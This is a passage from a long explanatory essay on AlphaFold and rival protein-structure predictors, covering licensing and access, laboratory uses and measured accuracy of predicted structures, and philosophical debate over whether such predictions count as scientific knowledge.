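Google DeepMind has since relaxed the licence on the code, which originally barred commercial use. By June 2026 its *AlphaFold 3* code page listed the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows it. The weights stayed restricted, and the code can run the model but not train it, so a company would have to write its own training program and produce its own weights. The server's daily limit also rose, to 20 jobs soon after the launch and to 30 by the time of *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

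### Independent copies

Several groups trained their own weights. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, before AlphaFold 3's weights were available. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Boltz, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built Protenix. AlQuraishi and others in the OpenFold consortium launched OpenFold3 in October 2025.

By early 2026, models of this type had come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'*. Copying took a great deal of duplicated work, as the open letter had predicted, but the pseudocode was more useful than its critics had expected.

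Some copies also added new abilities. Boltz-2, released in 2025, predicts binding affinity, which is how tightly a potential drug binds to its target. A structure shows where the drug sits, but a chemist choosing between two candidates also needs to know which binds more strongly. The usual way to calculate this is to simulate the physics, which takes a lot of computing time.

Companies can use OpenFold3 as well. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports on the launch, and five drug companies have been training the model on their private structures. This partly addresses AlQuraishi's complaint after the 2018 contest that drug companies held large private collections and contributed little to prediction. The companies could not have done this with AlphaFold 3, because its licence excludes them and its developers never released the training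 code.

### A model the company kept to itself

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), on 10 February 2026. The accompanying 27-page report gives results but almost no information about the method. IsoDDE predicts binding affinity better than Boltz-2 and the physics-based methods, and is also very accurate on antibodies, the proteins behind many of the best-selling drugs.

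AlQuraishi called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was most impressed by its accuracy on molecules very different from those in its training data, where such models usually perform poorly, and thought the company must have found something new. But he added that outsiders knew none of the details.

Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, told Scientific American that the models differed profoundly from other efforts and that the advance came from a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. The company has no plans to disclose more. It has clear commercial reasons for withholding the details, since it is developing its own drugs and has agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. Jaderberg hoped the report would spur on other teams, who can at least learn from it what is possible.

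How soon they can catch up depends partly on whether Isomorphic's lead came from private data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get other companies' unpublished structures, and that nobody outside the company could tell how much these had helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubted that they were essential, because his own team was still making gains with public data. Corso runs a competing project, which gives him a reason to be optimistic but also direct experience of how much models can still improve with public data.

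### Which terms make a tool infrastructure

A tool can serve as infrastructure without being completely open. Crystallographers plan their work around synchrotrons even though access to the X-ray beams is rationed. Dunbrack thought the AlphaFold Server, which also limits use, would suit a cell biologist interested in a few protein pairs. It would not suit someone who needs thousands of predictions or wants to improve the method, for whom it may be only a demonstration.

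| Tool | Open to companies? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold Database | Yes | Finished predictions only |
| AlphaFold 2 with ColabFold | Yes | Time and memory on the free service |
| AlphaFold Server | No | Daily quota, fixed list of ligands |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | No | Google's approval, no sharing, no training of rivals |
| OpenFold3 | Yes | Users supply the computing power |
| IsoDDE | Partners only | Others have no access |

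Reliable continued access is the requirement users can least do without. A laboratory that builds a five-year project around a tool takes a risk if the provider can change the terms halfway through. Google DeepMind raised the server's quota, but it could have lowered it. Laboratories that have downloaded AlphaFold 2 can keep using it whatever Google DeepMind decides. The independent copies of AlphaFold 3 give similar protection to people who need its capabilities. When Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team in 2026, CASP's founder John Moult told Scientific American that he doubted it would do serious harm, because other people were now doing the work too (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, 2026).

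Users also need to find out where a tool fails. After 2021, outsiders learned much about AlphaFold 2 by examining its components and retraining it. AlQuraishi pointed out that nobody could do this with AlphaFold 3 until the weights were available or someone rebuilt it. Users can catch individual mistakes with a website that returns thirty predictions a day, but searching for mistakes systematically that way is very slow.

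AlphaFold 2 and its database meet all these requirements. AlphaFold 3 meets them for many academics but not for any company, which is a large gap because its main advance was predicting how drugs bind. IsoDDE meets none of them, though Isomorphic never offered it as a public resource. The company trained it partly on public data, as the PDB's terms allow. Academics took roughly a year and a half to nearly match AlphaFold 3, using its pseudocode. For IsoDDE they have only a list of results to aim for, so catching up will probably take longer.

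## 2021 to 2025: how laboratories use predicted structures

Crystallographers quickly adopted AlphaFold 2 because its models made molecular replacement possible for proteins with no relative of known structure, such as the membrane receptor that Andrei Lupas's laboratory had submitted to CASP in 2020.

### A starting model for a crystal structure

Suppose a laboratory has grown crystals of a protein with no solved homolog and has measured their diffraction pattern. Terwilliger, Afonine and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, describe software that takes the measurements and the sequence and automates most of the remaining work:

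1. It runs AlphaFold 2 five times and keeps the model with the highest average pLDDT.
2. It deletes every amino acid with a pLDDT below 70 and cuts the rest into compact domains, because the angles between domains are often wrong.
3. It searches for the position of each piece in the crystal by molecular replacement, which gives a first set of phases and a first map.
4. It rebuilds the model to fit the map and recalculates the map as the model improves.
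5. It runs AlphaFold 2 again with the rebuilt model as a template, and repeats the cycle until the model stops changing.

For one example protein, PDB entry 7oa7, the first prediction had one good domain and one that was misshapen and out of position. The predicted backbone was off by 2.9 ångströms overall, but the prediction was still accurate enough to place in the crystal. After one round of rebuilding, the model covered 90% of the protein and matched the published backbone to about 0.1 ångströms. Using that model as a template, AlphaFold 2 produced a new one that covered 99% but was slightly less accurate, at 0.5 ångströms, because AlphaFold 2 uses the measurements only indirectly, through the template. Three cycles took about seven hours on four processors.

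The team tested the software on 215 structures that other laboratories had recently solved with experimental phasing, which suggests those laboratories had expected molecular replacement to fail. The software recovered 187 (87%) without the phasing information. In the successful cases, an average of 90% of the amino acids had a pLDDT of at least 70, compared with 50% in the failures. Most failures were easy to recognise because the rebuilt model fitted the measurements badly or the search had found no convincing position.

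All 215 data sets had already been solved by another method, so the test does not show how often a predicted model can solve data that nobody else could. There are individual examples, though. *Crystal structure of the monocupin ring-cleaving dioxygenase 5-nitrosalicylate 1,2-dioxygenase from Bradyrhizobium sp* reports that models built from the bacterial enzyme's relatives had failed, and that an AlphaFold 2 model then solved the structure quite easily. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports that models from RoseTTAFold, the rival program from David Baker's laboratory, solved four data sets that had resisted earlier attempts.

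A predicted model can bias the map towards itself, just as a solved homolog can. *Verification* presents a program that guards against this bias. It starts from fragments of the prediction, extends the structure from them, and then systematically removes the fragments. The remaining structure comes from the measurements rather than directly from the prediction.

AlphaFold 2 therefore contributes a first guess at the protein's shape. The laboratory still has to make the protein, grow the crystal, collect the data, and add to the model any DNA, drugs or ions visible in the map. The prediction can also help a little with growing the crystal, because its confidence scores suggest which floppy ends to cut off beforehand.

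### Fitting proteins into the nuclear pore

The nuclear pore complex is the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. A human pore contains about 1,000 protein molecules of roughly 30 kinds, arranged in three stacked rings around a central channel. Before 2022, the best models covered only 46% of the pore's scaffold, the rigid part that forms the rings.

Mosalaganti, Obarska-Kosinska and colleagues (2022), in *AI-based structure prediction empowers integrative structural analysis of human nuclear pores*, first made better maps using cryo-electron tomography, which images a frozen specimen from many angles and can do so inside a cell. For pores in purified nuclear membranes, the resolution was about 12 ångströms in two of the rings and 23 in the third. For the wider pores in intact cells, RCSB PDB's *Human nuclear pore complex (dilated)* lists a resolution of 50 ångströms.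 Even at 12 ångströms, a map shows the outlines of proteins but not the path of each chain, so the maps alone were not enough to build an atomic model.

AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold supplied the shapes of the individual proteins, and ColabFold predicted how some of them fit together in small groups. The team then used a program to try each shape in many positions in the map and calculate the probability of getting such a good fit by chance. An earlier model of the pore showed roughly where many of the parts belonged. Jan Kosinski, who co-led the work, told the European Molecular Biology Laboratory that the team had finally managed to place most of the parts that had been left over.

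The proteins ALADIN and NDC1 anchor the pore in the membrane, and neither had a known structure. ColabFold predicted with high confidence that they bind to each other, and an experiment that tags a protein's neighbours confirmed that they lie close together in cells. The predicted pair fitted the map at only two places in each repeating unit of the inner ring, and these were also the only places where the map showed material crossing the membrane. The team had not used the map to make the prediction, so this agreement is good evidence for it.

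Mosalaganti and colleagues also checked their predictions against X-ray structures that other groups had not yet released. They determined the structure of one pore protein, NUP155, themselves and found that AlphaFold 2 had most of the local details right. Pairs of proteins that should not bind gave low confidence scores. To check where they had placed the protein NUP210, they deleted its gene in human cells, and the ring they had assigned to it disappeared from the map.

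The finished model covers more than 90% of the scaffold and includes 25 of the roughly 30 kinds of protein. Simulations based on it suggest that the scaffold widens the pore and is not needed to hold the two nuclear membranes together at the pore's edge. But the model accounts for only 70 of the pore's roughly 120 megadaltons of mass. It leaves out the floppy chains that fill the channel and control what passes through, so it explains how the pore is built much better than how it selects molecules. *Unveiling the complexity* points out that AlphaFold is of little help with these chains because they have no fixed shape to predict.

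### A missing sperm protein

Biologists already knew most of the proteins in the nuclear pore, but not how they fitted together. For fertilisation, they lacked even a complete list of the proteins involved. Genetic experiments had identified about a dozen proteins that sperm and eggs need in order to join, but researchers had shown only one pair to bind directly: IZUMO1 on mammalian sperm and JUNO on the egg. Fish eggs have no JUNO. They use an unrelated protein called Bouncer, and nobody knew what it bound to on the sperm.

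Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna looked for missing partners with AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold 2 trained on complexes. The model predicted complexes far better than earlier tools. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, at least one group produced a successful model for 31% of the complexes in the 2020 CASP contest and for 90% in 2022, when most groups used AlphaFold-Multimer.

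Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024), in *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, paired four known zebrafish sperm proteins with each of about 1,400 membrane and secreted proteins made in the fish's testes. This gave some 5,600 pairs, far too many to test at the bench, so they ranked the pairs by AlphaFold-Multimer's confidence score for how the two proteins sit relative to each other. One of the top pairs was Izumo1 with Spaca6, which was surprising because the purified outer parts of the human versions do not seem to bind in a test tube. Another was Izumo1 with Tmem81, a protein nobody had studied. When the group entered all three proteins together, AlphaFold-Multimer predicted that they form a complex.

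The group chose Tmem81 partly for its high score and partly because it is present across vertebrates and is related to both of the other proteins. The group's 2023 preprint, *A conserved fertilization complex of Izumo1, Spaca6, and Tmem81*, reports that a colleague had independently found Tmem81 in an ordinary search for sequences related to Spaca6, so the group might have studied it without AlphaFold. However, the sequence search could not have shown that the three proteins form a complex, or how they might touch.

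Several experiments supported the prediction:

- Male fish and mice without the Tmem81 gene were sterile, and putting the gene back restored their fertility. Females without it were fertile.
- In zebrafish sperm that lacked any one of the three proteins, the other two fell to less than a tenth of their normal level or vanished. This is what one would expect if they stabilise each other.
- When the group pulled Tmem81 or Izumo1 out of zebrafish sperm, the other two proteins came with it. The human versions also stuck together when cells produced all three.
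- The group altered amino acids at the predicted contacts between the proteins in living fish, and concluded from the males' fertility that the complex has to form for fertilisation to work.

The knockouts also showed that zebrafish sperm without Tmem81 could not stick to the egg, whereas mouse sperm without it stuck normally but could not fuse. This difference was not apparent from the predicted structure.

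AlphaFold-Multimer also placed Bouncer in a cleft between Izumo1 and Spaca6. Tmem81 belongs to the complex but does not form part of the cleft. In 2023 Bouncer's position was only a prediction. For the final paper, the group made human cells produce the fish sperm proteins and added purified Bouncer, which bound only when the cells made both Izumo1 and Spaca6. They also mutated the predicted contact points to test whether Bouncer binds there.

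The evidence for mammals is less direct. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted that JUNO can bind IZUMO1 while IZUMO1 is part of the complex. But its training data included experimental structures of IZUMO1 bound to JUNO, so it was very likely to predict that contact. The group did not experimentally determine the atomic structure of the whole complex in fish or mammals.

Another group, led by Luca Jovine, reached a similar model at about the same time by prediction alone. *Deep learning insights into the architecture of the mammalian egg-sperm fusion synapse* proposes a complex of five proteins: the same three on the sperm, plus JUNO and CD9 on the egg. The reviews published with the paper list the lack of experimental validation as a weakness and cite the Vienna group's work as important support for part of the model. Two groups using the same program can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement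 is much weaker evidence than the sterility of the fish and mice.

### How often confident predictions are wrong

The fertility experiments could show that three proteins bind, but not whether the prediction placed each atom correctly. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this kind of accuracy by comparing AlphaFold 2's predictions with crystallographic maps of 102 proteins. These maps were the best results from the team's earlier test on 215 structures.

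The PDB entries fitted the maps much better than the AlphaFold 2 predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56. The team had made the maps from the diffraction data and AlphaFold 2 models, without using the PDB entries, so any bias should have favoured the predictions. The result counts against some scientists' suggestion that where a prediction and a PDB entry disagree, the prediction might be the better of the two.

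The team also measured how far each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its position in the PDB entry. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures, each pair showing the same protein in two crystal forms. These pairs differ slightly because proteins are flexible and their neighbours in the crystal press on them in different places.

| | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
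|---|---|---|
| pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| pLDDT 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| pLDDT 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The typical error in the parts predicted with very high confidence is small, about twice the difference between two crystal forms of the same protein. The more serious problem is that 10% of the amino acids in those parts were off by more than 2 ångströms. A model can therefore be excellent overall and still be wrong in the one loop a biologist cares about.

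Much of the difference came from slight distortion across the whole protein or from domains at slightly wrong angles, but there were also local errors. Among side chains with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% differed clearly from the PDB entry, and the measurements firmly ruled out about a third of those, or 7% of the total. Between two crystal forms of the same protein, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. Amino acids that the original papers had specifically discussed, often because of their role in the protein's function, were predicted wrongly just as often as the rest.

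These figures probably overstate AlphaFold 2's accuracy, because 86% of amino acids in the sample had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. On the other hand, a mismatch with a crystal structure is not always an error. In one protein, the map was blurred where the prediction differed from it, and the chain may adopt the predicted shape some of the time.

Most of the team develop software for determining structures experimentally, so they have some stake in the continued need for experiments. But they have also built AlphaFold 2 into that software, and their results agree with DeepMind's own estimates of how often side chains are wrong.

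Whether such errors matter depends on what the model is used for. Paul Adams, a member of the team, told Berkeley Lab that the models are very useful for comparing the overall shapes of proteins to study their evolution, but that "there is no substitute for experimental data" when fitting a drug into a binding site.

### What AlphaFold 2 leaves out

Some differences between a prediction and an experiment arise because AlphaFold 2 does not account for bound molecules or chemical conditions. Users also cannot specify sugars that the cell has attached to the protein, which can change its structure too.

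AlphaFold also normally gives a single shape, so one model of HIV-1 protease can show the flaps open or closed but not both. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, a 2023 editorial in three crystallography journals, adds that a mutation may destabilise a protein without changing the predicted structure much, because the mutant sequence still matches the patterns the program has learned. Other programs can estimate the loss of stability, and according to the editorial they work as well with an AlphaFold model as with an experimental structure.

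To predict the structure of a complex, the user has to specify how many copies of each protein to include, whereas a crystal or a cryo-EM map can show the number. Experiments also reveal unexpected features, such as a metal ion or a chemical bond between two parts of the chain.

The newer AlphaFold 3 and its independent reproductions fill some of these gaps by accepting ligands, ions and some chemical modifications. They still tend to predict one dominant shape, probably because crystal structures make up around 85% of the PDB and usually show a protein in one state.

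Alex Bronstein of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and colleagues try to get the missing shapes from laboratory data with a new method, experiment-guided AlphaFold. It steers AlphaFold 3's diffusion process so that a set of structures, taken together, agrees with the measurements. The sequence still limits the results to plausible proteins, while the data determine which shapes appear and how much they vary.

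ISTA's *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026) describes a method that uses laboratory measurements to guide AlphaFold's predictions. With NMR measurements of the small protein ubiquitin, the method produced a broader range of shapes than AlphaFold 3 did. With a cryo-EM map of a fibre of amyloid-beta, a protein that forms clumps in Alzheimer's disease, it corrected the surface where two molecules meet, which AlphaFold 3 had got completely wrong. In crystal data from another protein, it found shapes that the usual methods had missed. Its developers still call it a proof of concept, and because it helps only when measurements are available, it is more a way to interpret experiments than to replace them.

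### Hypotheses, and reviewers who wanted no more experiments

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". This means using a model to choose the next experiment, such as which amino acid to mutate, and then using the result to decide whether to keep the model. *Structural Parasitology Meets Nanomedicine*, a 2026 review, gives the same advice about a water channel in the parasite *Leishmania donovani* that has no full experimental structure. It suggests using a predicted structure to choose parts of the pore to investigate, but warns against treating the predicted shape as established.

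Calling the best predictions "hypotheses" may understate their reliability, since few hypotheses come with a tested confidence estimate for every amino acid. But the estimate is an average over many proteins. About one in ten positions predicted with very high confidence will be substantially wrong, and the estimate doesn't show which ones. A chemist about to spend a year on a drug therefore has a practical reason to check the binding site experimentally first.

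The 2023 editorial complained that, according to anecdotal reports, some reviewers of grants and papers believed AlphaFold had made experimental structural biology redundant. It gives no count of such reviews, so the problem may have been rare. Rejecting a proposal on those grounds would still have been a serious mistake if the experiment was meant to find a drug's position or a protein's second shape, since AlphaFold 2 could provide neither.

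The reviewers would have had a better case against a proposal only to determine another ordinary protein's structure. The editorial partly concedes this, saying that molecular replacement with predicted models had already become standard practice and that papers reporting the resulting structures must add something new to biological understanding.

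## 2020 to 2025: whether a prediction is scientific knowledge

After AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 CASP round, CASP co-founder John Moult said that "in some sense, the problem is solved" (quoted in Nature's *After AlphaFold*). In the organisers' report on the round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) call the results a solution to the classical protein-folding problem, at least for single proteins. Mohammed AlQuraishi agreed in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, and thought most people at the meeting did too.

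Researchers who study how proteins fold disagreed. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, replied in *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold's advance* that AlphaFold predicts a protein's dominant structure but not how the protein folds into it. In *Protein folds vs. protein folding*, Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2022) compared using AlphaFold to skipping to the last scene of a film and learning how the story ends but not why.

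This disagreement is partly about terminology, since "the folding problem" covers both prediction and explanation. AlphaFold 2 solved the prediction problem for most single proteins. Chen and colleagues apply a stricter standard, which also appears in an earlier letter to *Science*. They would call the problem solved only when someone can compute structures from the underlying physics and chemistry, which rules out any program that learns from examples, however accurate.

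Chen and colleagues think a physical theory of folding is within reach, and they sketch part of one. Hydrogen bonds force most of a folded chain into helices and flat strands. Hen egg lysozyme, which has 129 amino acids, contains about ten such segments. If each can be either a helix or a strand, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, multiplied by the limited number of ways that short loops can connect them. Levinthal counted 10^300 possible shapes for a slightly longer protein. A much smaller number would help explain how a chain folds in seconds, which a database of finished shapes cannot explain by itself.

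### Building AlphaFold, running it, and its output

People who argue about whether AlphaFold "does science" often treat three different things as one. The first is the work people did to build the system, which was research by any ordinary standard. DeepMind's team tried out designs, removed parts to see which mattered, and submitted the result to a blind test.

Running the finished system is a calculation in which the network applies some 93 million learned numbers to a sequence supplied by a biologist. The run doesn't change those numbers, so the network learns nothing from the protein. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that valuable predictions alone do not make a predictive model an AI scientist. People choose its problem, its training data and its measure of success. King contrasts such models with Adam, a robot his team built to study yeast genes. Adam generated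 competing hypotheses, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated their probabilities. Although King has an obvious interest in a definition that Adam meets, the difference between Adam and predictive models is real.

AlphaFold's output is a claim about how the atoms of one protein are arranged. Galli (2023), in *Structure Representation of Deep-Learning Models*, argues that a predicted model represents its target protein. But an inaccurate map also represents a city, so Galli's argument does not settle whether the claim is knowledge.

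The question is hard because engineers can write down every step of AlphaFold's calculation but cannot explain in biological terms why it predicts a particular shape for a particular sequence. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) calls AlphaFold an oracle for this reason. By the paper's standard, scientists understand something when they can apply the underlying principles in new situations without a full computation, and AlphaFold does not directly give them such principles. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that AlphaFold 2 itself has some understanding of protein biochemistry, if understanding means modelling how things depend on each other, as one philosophical account holds. It treats whether humans gain any understanding as a separate question.

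### Three claims that conflict

A philosopher at the London School of Economics took up the status of the predictions in a 2024 preprint, revised in 2025. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, considers three claims:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed by experiment is not scientific knowledge unless it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
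3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. A principle is strongly opaque if no human knows it and no human has any way to access it.

Each is plausible. In support of the first, Zakharova points out that scientists use structures from the AlphaFold Database without checking them. One drug-discovery team designed molecules to fit a predicted structure and tested the molecules in the laboratory, but did not test the structure itself.

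The second claim explains why astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061, since they can derive its return from a known theory. A good record alone does not seem to be enough for knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets will almost certainly lose, but does not know that this ticket will lose. Zakharova also imagines a "science guru" who often guesses correctly which future discoveries will deserve a Nobel Prize, but nobody would say that the guru had already made those discoveries.

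For the third claim, Zakharova imagines a black box that falls from the sky. It would be absurd to count its contents as part of science if nobody could ever read them.

But the three claims cannot all be true of AlphaFold. If its unconfirmed predictions are knowledge, then by the second claim they must follow from a principle that is also knowledge. No human knows such a principle, so it must be hidden in the network, in which case it is not knowledge by the third claim.

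Zakharova gives up the third claim, drawing on the work of the philosopher Alexander Bird. Bird holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a whole and does not depend on what any individual has in mind. For example, a reviewed textbook in a library can contain knowledge that nobody is currently thinking about. Bird sets three conditions for such knowledge: it can be expressed in statements, some process filters out false ones, and the results feed into further research or decisions.

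AlphaFold's predictions seem to meet all three conditions. They are statements about proteins, researchers have published tests of their accuracy, and laboratories use them. In the revised version of *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, Zakharova argues that the hidden principle also meets the conditions. Bird called access by people the main way knowledge plays its part in society. Zakharova considers this a historical accident, since humans have done the science until now.

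### Where a critic can resist

An empiricist would reject the first claim and say that a prediction becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. Zakharova answers that scientists have often accepted predictions earlier than that. Astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone identified it through a telescope in 1846. But the example also supports the empiricist, because Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who predicted Neptune, later used the same theory to infer a planet inside Mercury's orbit that does not exist.

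Critics can also point out that laboratories treat predicted and experimental structures differently. Crystallographers delete the low-confidence parts of predictions, and the group that predicted a fertilisation complex spent years testing it in fish and mice. Zakharova's description fits some drug research better than this work.

Another option is to loosen the second claim so that an unconfirmed prediction could also count as knowledge if it came from enough data by a method that reliably filters out errors. The predictions could then be knowledge even if the network contained no real principle, and nobody would have to accept that there is knowledge no human can access. Zakharova objects that this version only restates that AlphaFold is reliable, without explaining how the predictions relate to the principle behind them.

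This objection is not very convincing, because a method's reliability is often what justifies a belief. The lottery example is also less of a problem than it looks, because a ticket holder has no evidence about that particular ticket, whereas AlphaFold 2 uses the protein's own sequence and related sequences. Its confidence scores also vary from protein to protein, and CASP and later comparisons with new structures show how reliable those scores are, at least for proteins whose structures laboratories can solve.

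The lottery problem still applies to fine details, since about one in ten amino acids predicted with very high confidence is well out of place. If these errors were independent, a binding site made of ten such amino acids would have all ten placed correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The real figure is probably higher because errors tend to cluster. Still, a biologist could reasonably claim to know a protein's overall fold from a prediction without claiming to know the exact shape of its binding site.

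Zakharova's argument is weakest where it extends Bird's conditions from the predictions to the principle. Nobody has stated the principle, reviewers have tested only the predictions, and laboratories use only the structures. Zakharova replies that the hidden mechanism influences research through its outputs. By that reasoning, the inner workings of any reliable device would become knowledge as soon as people acted on its readings.

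### Whether a hidden principle exists, and whether humans can read it

Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that AlphaFold has found a principle of folding. If it has not, its predictions would not be knowledge under the second claim as Zakharova states it. Outeiral and colleagues found that the prediction programs' intermediate shapes did not match those seen in experiments. This is evidence against the programs having found a principle of how chains fold, but not against their having found a rule that connects sequences to finished shapes.

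More recent work suggests that people can read at least part of what such networks have learned. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied three programs: OpenFold, Boltz-1 and ESMFold, which uses a language model of protein sequences in place of an alignment. They took the internal numbers that a program computed for a hairpin (two neighbouring strands joined by a tight turn) and inserted them while it was processing a protein with a helix in that place. They also did the reverse. When they inserted the numbers throughout the main part of the network, about 40% of some 10,000 attempts produced the inserted shape. When they changed one block at a time, changes to the sequence table worked best in the early blocks. Changes to the pair table worked later, although in Boltz-1 they worked across most of the network.

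The team also found a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates positively from negatively charged amino acids. Without changing the sequence, they shifted the numbers for two neighbouring helices towards opposite charges, and all three programs sometimes produced hairpins instead. When they shifted both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge, ESMFold moved the strands about 10 ångströms further apart on average. The programs have therefore learned the familiar chemical rule that opposite charges attract and like charges repel. The altered structures sometimes had broken chains or colliding atoms, and the experiments do not show that a real protein would behave this way.

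In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) broke ESMFold's internal states down into thousands of simpler features and used a language model to label each one from the amino acids or pairs of amino acids that activated it. Features from the folding part of the network made it much easier to tell which amino acids touch than features from ESMFold's own protein language model did alone.

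Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, weakened and slightly blurred AlphaFold 2's learned weights, running them in OpenFold. As the damage spread through more of the network's blocks, the contacts in the small protein ubiquitin broke in the order that folding experiments had established. Random changes of the same size produced only broken structures. The match is striking, but it covers only one very well-studied protein. For KaiB, a protein that switches between two folds, the method never recovered the second fold.

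This evidence weakens the case that the network's principle is strongly opaque, meaning that humans have no way to access it, though it doesn't amount to a theory of folding. If researchers can gradually work out what the network has learned, there is less reason to give up the third claim. For now, the principle is mostly unknown, which is more common in science than strong opacity.

### Telescopes, sequencers and fitted models

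The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 2004 that scientists can rely on an instrument they do not understand because its designers built established theory into it. Zakharova objects that this reasoning does not apply to AlphaFold, because its designers used some biological knowledge but had no general theory of folding to build in.

The history of the telescope shows that this difference is not decisive. Galileo published his discovery of Jupiter's moons in 1610, a year before Johannes Kepler published an explanation of how the telescope's lenses work together. People could check a telescope by looking through it at distant ships and buildings, then seeing them up close. CASP gives biologists a similar check on AlphaFold. Understanding the optics later helped astronomers improve telescopes and recognise the errors they introduce, and an explanation of AlphaFold's errors would be useful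 for the same reason.

A DNA sequencer is a closer comparison, because it also gives a confidence score for each position. A common threshold corresponds to an expected error rate of one letter in a thousand. Chemists understand the reactions in the most widely used machines, but some newer sequencers pull a strand of DNA through a tiny pore, measure the electric current and use a neural network to turn it into letters. Biologists accept those readings, so an opaque step does not disqualify an instrument.

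The more important difference is that the telescope and the sequencer receive signals from the objects they measure, light from Jupiter in one case and a signal produced by the DNA in the sample in the other. AlphaFold 2 never receives a signal from the protein whose structure it predicts, so it cannot detect an unexpected metal ion. In this respect a prediction is more like a calculated value than a measurement.

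Experimental structures also depend on calculation, since crystallographers use background knowledge to help fit a model to their data. In *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*, Helliwell describes using an AlphaFold prediction as the starting model for a sheep liver enzyme he had studied for his doctorate in the 1970s. He placed the predicted structure of the human version in the sheep enzyme's crystal by computer and refined it against X-ray data with a resolution of 2 ångströms. The refined model disagreed with the measurements by 21%, which is normal for such data, and the map clearly showed a sulphate ion and water molecules that the prediction lacked. Helliwell concluded that a prediction could have saved him about a year of his doctorate.

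Helliwell offered this as an answer to critics who had compared AlphaFold's accuracy with that of structures at a resolution no better than about 4 ångströms. It does not fully answer them, because refinement moves the atoms, so the final fit does not measure how accurate the original prediction was. But the exercise shows how a predicted structure differs from an experimental one. Helliwell's model became experimental because he refined it against measurements of the real protein, which allowed him to correct errors in the prediction.

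### Tools and ideas

Historians and scientists have long disagreed about whether new ideas or new tools drive science. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes revolutions in which one set of concepts replaces another, while Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) focuses on the instruments of particle physics. The physicist Freeman Dyson used the two books to name two kinds of revolution. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, he argued in a 2012 essay that tools matter as much as ideas, or even more. In a passage quoted in *kuhn and galison* (2019), Dyson wrote that both pictures are true and "neither is complete". He thought Kuhn saw science as a theoretical physicist does, taking the experimental data for granted.

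AlphaFold fits Galison's picture of scientific change better than Kuhn's. It let biologists do work that had been too slow or expensive, without requiring them to change their idea of what a protein is. Chen and colleagues see AlphaFold as an intermediate stage. They compare it to the history of astronomy, in which Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Kepler found patterns in them, and Newton explained the patterns with physics. For them, the PDB is like Brahe's observations and AlphaFold is like Kepler's patterns, but the equivalent of Newton's theory is still to come.

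AlphaFold falls short of the comparison with Kepler in one respect, because Kepler gave Newton three short laws, while AlphaFold gives theorists millions of structures and a network that is hard to read. Its output is more like a huge extension of Brahe's tables. Researchers who try to find charge and distance inside the networks come closer to Kepler's work, since they are looking for compact rules that people can use elsewhere.

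A compact theory of protein structure may not exist. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, argues that Newton could write simple laws because a planet's orbit does not depend on the details of its atoms. A protein's shape, however, depends on many interactions between individual atoms, all acting at about the same scale. Chen and colleagues' estimate for lysozyme is still a reason to keep looking for a compact theory, because it suggests that simple physical limits rule out most of the possibilities.

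AlQuraishi felt that something would be lost if no explanation of folding were found. In an interview with McDonough (2024) for *Did AI Solve the Protein-Folding Problem?*, he asked whether people who predict folding without understanding it are "even legitimately doing science anymore". He expected large practical benefits, but said that understanding was what had driven scientists in the past.

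### The case for and against calling the output research

One argument for calling a predicted structure research is that it replaces work that already counted as research. In 2019, a laboratory that worked out the fold of an unfamiliar protein could publish it as a finding, and a student could earn a doctorate for it. A confident AlphaFold prediction answers the same question. Other scientists can check its confidence against blind tests, and they often build on it without repeating the work. Experimental structures also contain errors, rely on background knowledge, and do not explain how the chain folded, so none of these is a good reason to exclude predictions.

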